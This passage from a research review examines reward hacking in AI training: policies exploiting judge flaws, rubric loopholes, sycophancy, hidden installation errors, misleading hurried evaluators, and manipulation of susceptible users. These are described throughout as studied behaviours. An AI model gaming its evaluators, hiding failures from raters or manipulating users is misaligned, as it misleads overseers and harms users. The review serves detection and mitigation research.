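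The proportions were similar across subjects and judges, and hardly changed during training. These are ordinary marking errors, which training made more frequent. Longer answers probably contributed to the increase, because they give a lenient judge more text to match against the criteria. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one.

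### Which flaws a policy finds, and how fast

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting a known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second judge checks only for a planted feature. The policy's reward is

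rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

The researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could see when the planted bonus began to drive it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two tasks, giving health advice and following instructions. The planted features were specific words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a set format. The model exploited the planted feature in six of the eight combinations of task and feature.

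How soon exploitation appeared depended on whether the feature was already associated with good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio over the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation. If 20% of good answers and 10% of the others contain a feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the feature is unrelated to quality, and a ratio below 1 means it is less common in good answers.

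| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health advice | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

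Within each task, a lower odds ratio went with a later start. A likely reason is that rewarding good answers also makes the features that accompany them more common, whereas the two parts of the reward conflict when a feature accompanies poor answers. However, there were only six runs, and with three per task, this exact order would arise in both tasks by chance once in 36 times.

Once exploitation had begun, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When the researchers asked the original model for each feature, it produced the specific words every time, blessings in 99% of attempts, self-praise in 95% and the set format in 66%. The set format was also the only feature that spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of answers. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made almost no difference. This explanation has less support than the one for the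 starting step, because only one feature was both difficult and slow.

Training with a planted bias could leave a model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8. It scored 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

A feature also has to appear in the policy's answers before training can reinforce it. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains the two combinations without exploitation, blessings when following instructions and the set format in health advice. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the role of frequency directly, using mathematics problems and the flaws that real AI judges already had. Some of these judges accept a single opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. For each such pattern, the researchers estimated its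 exposure before training:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time receives about six undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time receives fewer than one if it appears in only 0.3% of answers. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only six.

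The original 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced any of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and without added examples it never exploited them in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore made the patterns more common in the main runs by replacing about a quarter of the policy's fine-tuning examples with ones that contained them. The rule also predicted all six runs in which they replaced less than 4%.

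Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Few other answers to these problems earn a reward, so GRPO gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times the advantage it gave one on easy problems. This is a concern for specialised tasks, where a model that rarely gives a good answer may gain most from a bad answer that still earns a reward.

### What the rubric leaves out

The second half of the study by Mahmoud and colleagues concerns answers that satisfy the rubric but are worse overall. They took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, models from the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The graders without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

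| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The proposed cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. An AI model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward the presence of a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%, so an answer could fail all of the latter and still earn about 90% of the reward. During training, the policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the inclusion criteria and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the others. Such an imbalance is hard to avoid, because whoever writes a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain but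 not every way it could be wrong or padded.

Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over this run. For any given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria also tended to be longer and to contain more claims, including more false ones. The share of claims that were false was not linked to the number of criteria met, so the policy apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims. For a patient, one dangerous error among thirty correct statements may still outweigh the benefit of a more complete answer.

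HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion and 22.5% on correctness and prohibitions. When the researchers repeated the comparison on its prompts, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. The smaller drop fits the explanation, although the prompts differed in other ways.

The evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics with more prohibitions to see whether quality held up. They also trained each combination of subject and judge only once. The graders were also models, instructed to score conciseness, count false claims and rank an accurate short answer above a long list with several errors. Those instructions favour the original model's style over that of a policy that learned to be exhaustive. Most patients would probably also want concise, accurate answers,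 but physicians did not compare the models' responses, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a more controlled experiment, suggests that the problem lies in the weighted sum, which lets easy extras make up for missing urgent advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics three times and measured two scores. Coverage, the usual HealthBench score, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, based on physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, one trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of these required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

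The researchers then kept the criteria word for word and changed only how the judge combined them. One version grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. An answer that met two of three equally weighted criteria would get two-thirds of the credit under the weighted sum but none under this rule. Grouping the criteria raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge give one score for the whole list raised it to 36.7, which may help explain why that method did best for Gunjal and colleagues. Other changes hardly helped. Halving the length limit gave 27.1, changing the weights gave 25.3, and a KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning.

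The way the criteria were combined therefore caused part of the decline. But every rubric-trained policy in the medical comparison remained far below the original model's 54.1, so the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may also have contributed. In science, combining the same criteria differently recovered little, and in creative writing, rubric training improved the answers. An AI model applied the physicians' criteria, so this experiment does not measure clinical benefit either. It does show that HealthBench scores, including those in the judge comparison above, can rise while advice on the most important point gets worse.

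A rubric can also contain a wrong criterion. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection, so an honest answer must say that no probability can be derived. But Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full credit on this point for "0.0%", treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

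The researchers had eleven models write rubrics for 150 such questions, and another model tried to write a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as an honest one. It succeeded on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the lowest success rate was 36%, but no dishonest answer succeeded against rubrics based on a certified list of permitted and forbidden claims. Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for all three models tested, but only to between 22% and 49%.

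These rates are rough because they depend on which model checks for dishonesty. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model and kept the same rubrics, answers and scores, the rate went from 33.3% to 75.6%. The attacker could also read the rubric, which a policy in training cannot do, so the test shows how many rubrics contain a loophole, not how many of those loopholes a policy would find.

### Stronger judges and less predictable rubrics

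A stronger judge removes most undeserved credit, as the exploitation rates show. It also partly limits the damage from gaps in the rubric. In the comparison without a rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the strong judge more than halved the decline in overall quality in medicine and reduced it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. But quality still declined, and stronger judges cost more to run.

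Accuracy on ordinary answers is also a poor guide to how easily a judge can be exploited. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to check mathematics. The fine-tuned version was more accurate (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted a lone opening brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in one. A developer choosing a judge should therefore also test it on empty or evasive answers, especially those the policy already tends to give.

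Another option is to give the judge less to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed rules for criteria that a program can check and shows the judge only the context it needs for the rest. The method suits a criterion such as a numerical dose better than one such as tact.

Rubric dropout makes the reward less predictable. At each training step, the algorithm ignores a random subset of the criteria. It ignores the same ones for every answer to a prompt so that the scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is ignored. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini as the judge in training and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, as the judge in testing. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy on test prompts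 from other datasets.

| Subject | Peak without dropout | Steps 400–600, no dropout | Steps 400–600, 30% dropout | Steps 400–600, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better policy than either dropout run gave on average later in training. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers cannot afford the stronger judge's scores to find the peak. Across policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, dropout's largest late gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, and one setting showed no gain. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters.

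The limited effect makes sense, because over many steps dropout still favours the same answers on average. It mainly adds noise, especially to rewards that depend on a single criterion. Dropout works less well when several criteria express the same requirement. If three do, and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the scores given by the stronger judge in both subjects and at every model size. Neither version adds criteria that are missing from the rubric. Most of the comparisons rest on one run per setting.

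### Repairing the rubric

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to find a rubric's gaps before training starts. One AI agent writes an answer that earns full marks but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. A repair agent then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric for a question about the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia. The revised rubric added a check for that error.

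The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt picked the better answer 70.11% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 77.09% for RubricArmor. The number of criteria barely changed, so the gain did not come from longer lists. Accuracy was only 71.69% when the attacking agent described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

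Training with RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies and five measures, though some margins were small. For Qwen3-4B, the length-adjusted share of answers preferred to a reference rose from 39.95% before training to 42.15% with the best competing rubrics and 42.43% with RubricArmor's. The tests used general requests and an AI judge, and they did not measure exploitation directly. An attacking agent can find only defects that both it and the confirming judge can detect, so an error that both accept as good medical practice would remain in the rubric.

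A policy may also develop tricks that no one anticipated. *CARE* (2026) therefore argues for updating rubrics during training, much as developers refit a reward model with fresh comparisons. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, the DR Tulu project, which trains models to write research reports, does this by adding negative rules as training reveals new exploits. These rules address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because they penalise what an answer should avoid. However, a rule is added only after an exploit has become common enough to notice, and only if the system that writes the rules identifies the behaviour as a fault.

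A single correction may achieve little. In two of their mathematics runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern that the policy had exploited. The policy then exploited another pattern, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Those judges had several serious flaws, so the delay might be longer with a sounder judge, but the result suggests that corrections have to continue throughout training.

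### Knowing when to stop

Continual updates and early stopping both depend on noticing when training has gone wrong, which the training judge's score does not show. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads a run's prompts, answers and total scores, compares early answers with late ones, and looks for features that have become common in high-scoring answers. It detected exploitation in all six CHERRL runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined the policy's written reasoning one step at a time missed exploitation in three of the six runs. Every run contained exploitation, so this comparison does not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

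Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalisation gap. It compares the policy with itself. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

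A token is a word or fragment of a word. If the typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. Answers written with the rubric make a good target because they score much higher. In medicine, the panel gave the original model 0.75 when it could see the criteria, whereas policies trained with a weak judge never scored above about 0.38 without seeing them.

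In all four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training judge's score was highest at or near the end. In the medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's highest score. The gap is therefore an accurate signal, though the late decline it helps avoid was small in these runs.

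A more serious limit is that the gap measures how fully the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it cannot reveal what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training and so gave no reason to stop early. Yet the graders without the rubric preferred the original model to the final policy on 78.4% of prompts.

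## Approval and correctness when human evaluators cannot check the answer

Human evaluators, like AI judges, sometimes give answers undeserved credit. An evaluator approves an answer by accepting it or preferring it to another, whereas an answer is correct if it does what the designer wanted, such as naming the right dose. Feedback training rewards approval, so it produces correct answers only if evaluators can recognise them and choose them because they are correct.

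In an early OpenAI experiment, hurried raters favoured summaries that mostly copied the source. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Each model learned from 60,000 choices, in which a rater picked the best of four summaries. The trained models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles, and liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

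Copying served part of the goal by keeping summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, and the copying models made only supported statements in 26 and 29 of them, compared with 8 and 19 for a model with supervised fine-tuning. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but none about copying, so it makes sense that they preferred copied sentences to faulty paraphrases. The instructions do not explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives a likely reason, which is that raters wanted to work quickly and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied.

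OpenAI changed the raters' working conditions for its next summarisation project. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes about 80 contractors who were paid by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged. The researchers trained them, held video calls with them and monitored how often their judgments matched the researchers' own. These raters still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write the longest summaries allowed. Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which raters preferred one model's summaries to human-written ones from 70% to 65%. Even careful raters can therefore have a small bias, which training may enlarge.

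### How a slight bias among raters grows

The solution to the KL-penalised objective shows how fast a behaviour spreads. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and let t = 1/β, so that a higher t means stronger optimisation. The share of the best policy's answers that show the behaviour is N/Z, where

N = sum of reference probability × g × exp(t × reward)

Z = sum of reference probability × exp(t × reward)

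Differentiating either sum with respect to t multiplies each of its terms by that answer's reward. The quotient rule then gives

rate of change of the share = N′/Z − (N/Z) × (Z′/Z)

= average of (g × reward) − (average of g) × (average reward)

where the averages are over the policy's current answers. The last line is the covariance between the behaviour and the reward. If a share p of the answers currently show the behaviour, it equals

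p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it)

A behaviour becomes more common as long as answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't. This happens slowly while the behaviour is very rare.

Rewarding approval produces correctness only if evaluators keep favouring correct answers as the policy changes, even if its later answers are harder to judge. Evaluators can still make many mistakes without reversing the direction of training.

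A preference that would be hard to notice in any one rater's work can determine most of the policy's answers. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it over a correction 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the reference model agrees with the user in 20% of its answers, the best policy agrees in 65% at β = 0.1 and in 93% at β = 0.05.

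*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the covariance result to trace sycophancy to the raters. It measures rater bias as the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices accurately, this average equals the gap in average reward between the two kinds of answer. Light training therefore makes the policy more sycophantic if the average is positive and less sycophantic if it is negative.

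Counting how often agreement wins is not enough to tell whether light training will make it more common. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of these comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, at −0.09, so very light training makes agreement rarer. With heavier training, once β falls below about 10, agreement becomes more common than at the start, because the ordinary agreeing answers outscore the corrections and gain weight exponentially.

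Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They did not test this, but it would be consistent with the sycophancy of the GPT-4o version that OpenAI released in 2025.

The researchers tested whether public reward models trained on human comparisons give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. In one prompt, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guessed that it can. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models.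 The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%.

The gap also predicted the effect of optimisation. With best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its supervised starting point, but a single pair of models is weak evidence about the cause. The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain, because the instructions that produced the two sets of answers may also have changed the answers' tone and length, which the researchers did not control for.

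Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × log(average of exp(reward/β) for agreeing answers / the same average for correcting answers)

The averages are over the reference model's answers, and λ is zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the 55% example, λ is 0.2, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. Shapira and colleagues proved that the corrected policy has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference model. The correction therefore changes the other effects of training as little as possible.

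The correction stops sycophancy from growing but does not remove what was already there, so the policy in the example would still agree with the mistake 20% of the time. It also requires a detector that recognises agreement, including implied agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors. The developer must know which user beliefs are false, which is often difficult in medicine or law. The researchers did not test the correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

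### Raters who see only part of the work

When a model installs software or searches the web, much of its work is hidden from the rater. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses a rater who sees only a record of events, such as a log file. The rater infers what probably happened and prefers the record that suggests the better outcome. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours the policy with the highest apparent value, which may not have the highest true value.

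In one of their examples, a model has to install graphics software and can run the installation with error messages switched off. If the software does not appear in the log, the rater cannot tell whether the model skipped the step or hid a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time and that a success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping the step 0. The true expected value is then 2.5 if the model shows errors and 2.0 if it hides them.

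A trusting rater might think there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, and so value such a log at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 4.7 and showing them 2.5, so training favours hiding them. This incentive disappears only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

The general result follows from one equation:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

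If no policy both looks best to the rater and is truly best, the one that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the one that is truly best. The rater must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation deceptive inflation and the smaller underestimation overjustification. Deception here refers to the effect on the rater's beliefs, so a policy can be deceptive without any intention to deceive.

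Overjustification arises when raters are too suspicious. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a sceptical rater assumes the model skipped it. Training then rewards the model for printing a long log that the rater would rather not read. The researchers compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and has no time left to plan the next steps. Telling raters to be more suspicious can therefore replace one problem with the other.

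The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record, and that the rater does not know how the policy behaves. If the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the policy's apparent value would equal its true value. Developers could try to model the rater's beliefs and correct for them, but that may not be enough. In the graphics example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were on. The developer therefore cannot learn from the rater's choices how much worse it is to switch error messages off, however many comparisons the developer collects.

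Lang and colleagues tried correcting for the rater's beliefs in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed. The correction produced the best policy in three of them, although the researchers attribute one success to luck. They knew the simulated rater's beliefs exactly, but real raters' beliefs differ and would have to be estimated. Other options are to show raters the full record in a sample of cases, or to let them question the model about what it did.

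### The dispute over models that mislead evaluators

Evaluators may also have all the relevant material but too little time to use it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this on two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote code to solve a problem.

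For reading, the researchers compared a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments with one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, which they could consult. Ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

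| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that the false-positive rate, shown in the last column, rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These figures are percentage points, and the increases relative to the starting rates are 59% and 62%. Approval of the models' answers also rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

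Evaluators' comments and the models' answers suggest how this happened. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

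Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute what the reading results show. Their retrained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The training code had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length. In a check using GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. The policy therefore usually had to guess, and the reward could favour only arguments that sounded right.

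The critics fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which handles longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

Missing text cannot be the whole reason for the reward hacking in the original experiment, although Chandna and colleagues describe it that way. In a further test, they kept the new model and the reasoning step but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the full passage was necessary for the improvement. But reward hacking, which they defined as rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. This definition may miss the behaviour in question, since a policy can become more persuasive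 while its accuracy stays at chance.

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage to imitate people who do not have time to check a long text. They also said that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They stand by the claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

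This reply is only partly convincing. The evaluators in the human study could consult the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to imitate. The critics say the paper never mentioned the missing text. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, and the policy received part of it. Readers therefore could not have worked out the set-up from the table.

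Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, which was the most important measurement. The repaired model still answered 28% of questions wrongly, and nobody has measured how often hurried evaluators would accept those answers. The model's higher accuracy does not establish this false-positive rate, which concerns only wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain with the task-specific reward, and for programming they examined the data without repeating the training. They found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they did not expect these limits to explain most of the programming result.

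The programming result is therefore the better evidence that rewarding what a hurried evaluator checks can make wrong answers more convincing. It is still modest evidence, because there were only ten evaluators and the increase in their error rate had a borderline p-value of 0.049. The reading result shows what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has the necessary text. That is an extreme case of the problem Lang and colleagues describe, so the 24.1 points should not serve as an estimate for ordinary RLHF. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment cannot show how strong the effect is in normal training.

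### Experts who disagree

Qualified people disagree even when they have enough time and information. When Ziegler and colleagues each picked one answer from sets of four, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with the hired raters 46% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts and 38% on the sentiment of story continuations. Better instructions might bring the raters closer to the researchers, but the researchers often disagreed with each other even though they already shared an understanding of the task.

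Fitting one reward model to everyone's choices does not preserve a split in expert opinion. Suppose that 60% of specialists would recommend surgery for a condition and 40% physiotherapy, and that the reference model recommends each half the time. The pooled choices give surgery a reward advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. At β = 0.1, the best policy recommends surgery 98% of the time, and its recommendation doesn't tell the patient that 40% of specialists would choose physiotherapy. An answer that presents both options could avoid this, but only if raters prefer it to one that firmly supports their own view.

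Pooling raters' comparisons can also let non-experts outvote an expert. Suppose nine in ten raters prefer a clearly written answer by 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale, while the tenth recognises a dangerous drug interaction in it and prefers the alternative by 20 points. The average preference is 1.1 points against the dangerous answer. But the nine choose it 73% of the time and the tenth almost never does, so it wins 66% of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher reward. The expert's objection counts as only one choice, however serious the danger.

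Adding more evaluators helps only if each is right more often than not. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators on the reading task were right 57.1% of the time before the model was trained with the task-specific reward. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every question, a majority of five would be right 63% of the time. After training, each evaluator was right 41.5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a majority of five would be right 34% of the time, which is worse than a single evaluator, because the evaluators now tend to make the same mistake.

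Developers could give more weight to raters who do well on questions with known answers. This addresses differences in competence if the test questions resemble the difficult cases. It cannot resolve disagreements about values. Developers could also ask raters to describe an answer's faults instead of choosing between answers. OpenAI suggested this after the copying experiment, because two people who disagree about which fault matters most may still agree that both faults are real. A developer could then correct factual errors separately from deciding, for example, how cautious medical advice should be.

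Developers must choose whose judgment counts. OpenAI cautions against treating researchers' labels as the standard on questions where people disagree about the right behaviour, and recommends including people from the groups the system will affect. Another option is to have all raters follow one written policy, much as the feedback model in Constitutional AI follows written principles. This would make their labels more consistent, but the policy's writers would have to settle the disagreement themselves or instruct the model to tell users about it.

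## Users' ratings, edits and purchases as the reward

Users experience the consequences of a model's answers, which hired raters rarely do. A programmer finds out whether suggested code runs, and a customer finds out whether a product matches its description. Users' reactions could therefore correct some of the mistakes that raters make. They are also free and plentiful. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, handles over 400 million requests a day for its Tab model alone, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. By comparison, InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

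The main drawback is that the model can influence the person who supplies the reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a user's messages reveal a good deal about the user, and some products also store notes from earlier conversations, so the model can learn different tricks for different people. It can also change what users believe or do before they react.

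Users press a thumbs-up button, keep or delete some code, or most often do nothing. The developer has to decide what reward to assign to each of these reactions, because users seldom make the comparison between two answers to the same prompt that the Bradley-Terry formula requires.

### Accepted code and code that stays

GitHub's Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and an obvious measure of its success is how often the programmer accepts. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied 168,000 Copilot suggestions to 535 programmers. They found acceptance useful for deciding when to hide a suggestion, but warned that using it as a reward for choosing between suggestions can lower quality, because it can favour fragments over complete pieces of code.

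GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the original version aimed for the highest acceptance rate, which can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose programmers accept 60% of suggestions that save 10 characters and 30% of those that save 200. The short ones are accepted twice as often, but they save an average of 6 characters per suggestion shown, while the long ones save 60. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. This measure can reward useless text, because programmers may leave it in place if it is harmless. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning did produce overlong completions with too many comments, and the developers had to add a penalty for them.

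Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, has to learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so showing it pays only if p is above 25%. After training on live reactions, with a new version every two hours or less, the model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

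### Singling out susceptible users

Programmers usually want good code even when they accept bad code, but some chatbot users may reward an answer because it is harmful, for example because it encourages an addiction. Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns from such users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta with safety training, and had language models play the users and rate the conversations. They labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which needs only single answers marked good or bad, and repeated the process with new conversations.

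They used four settings:

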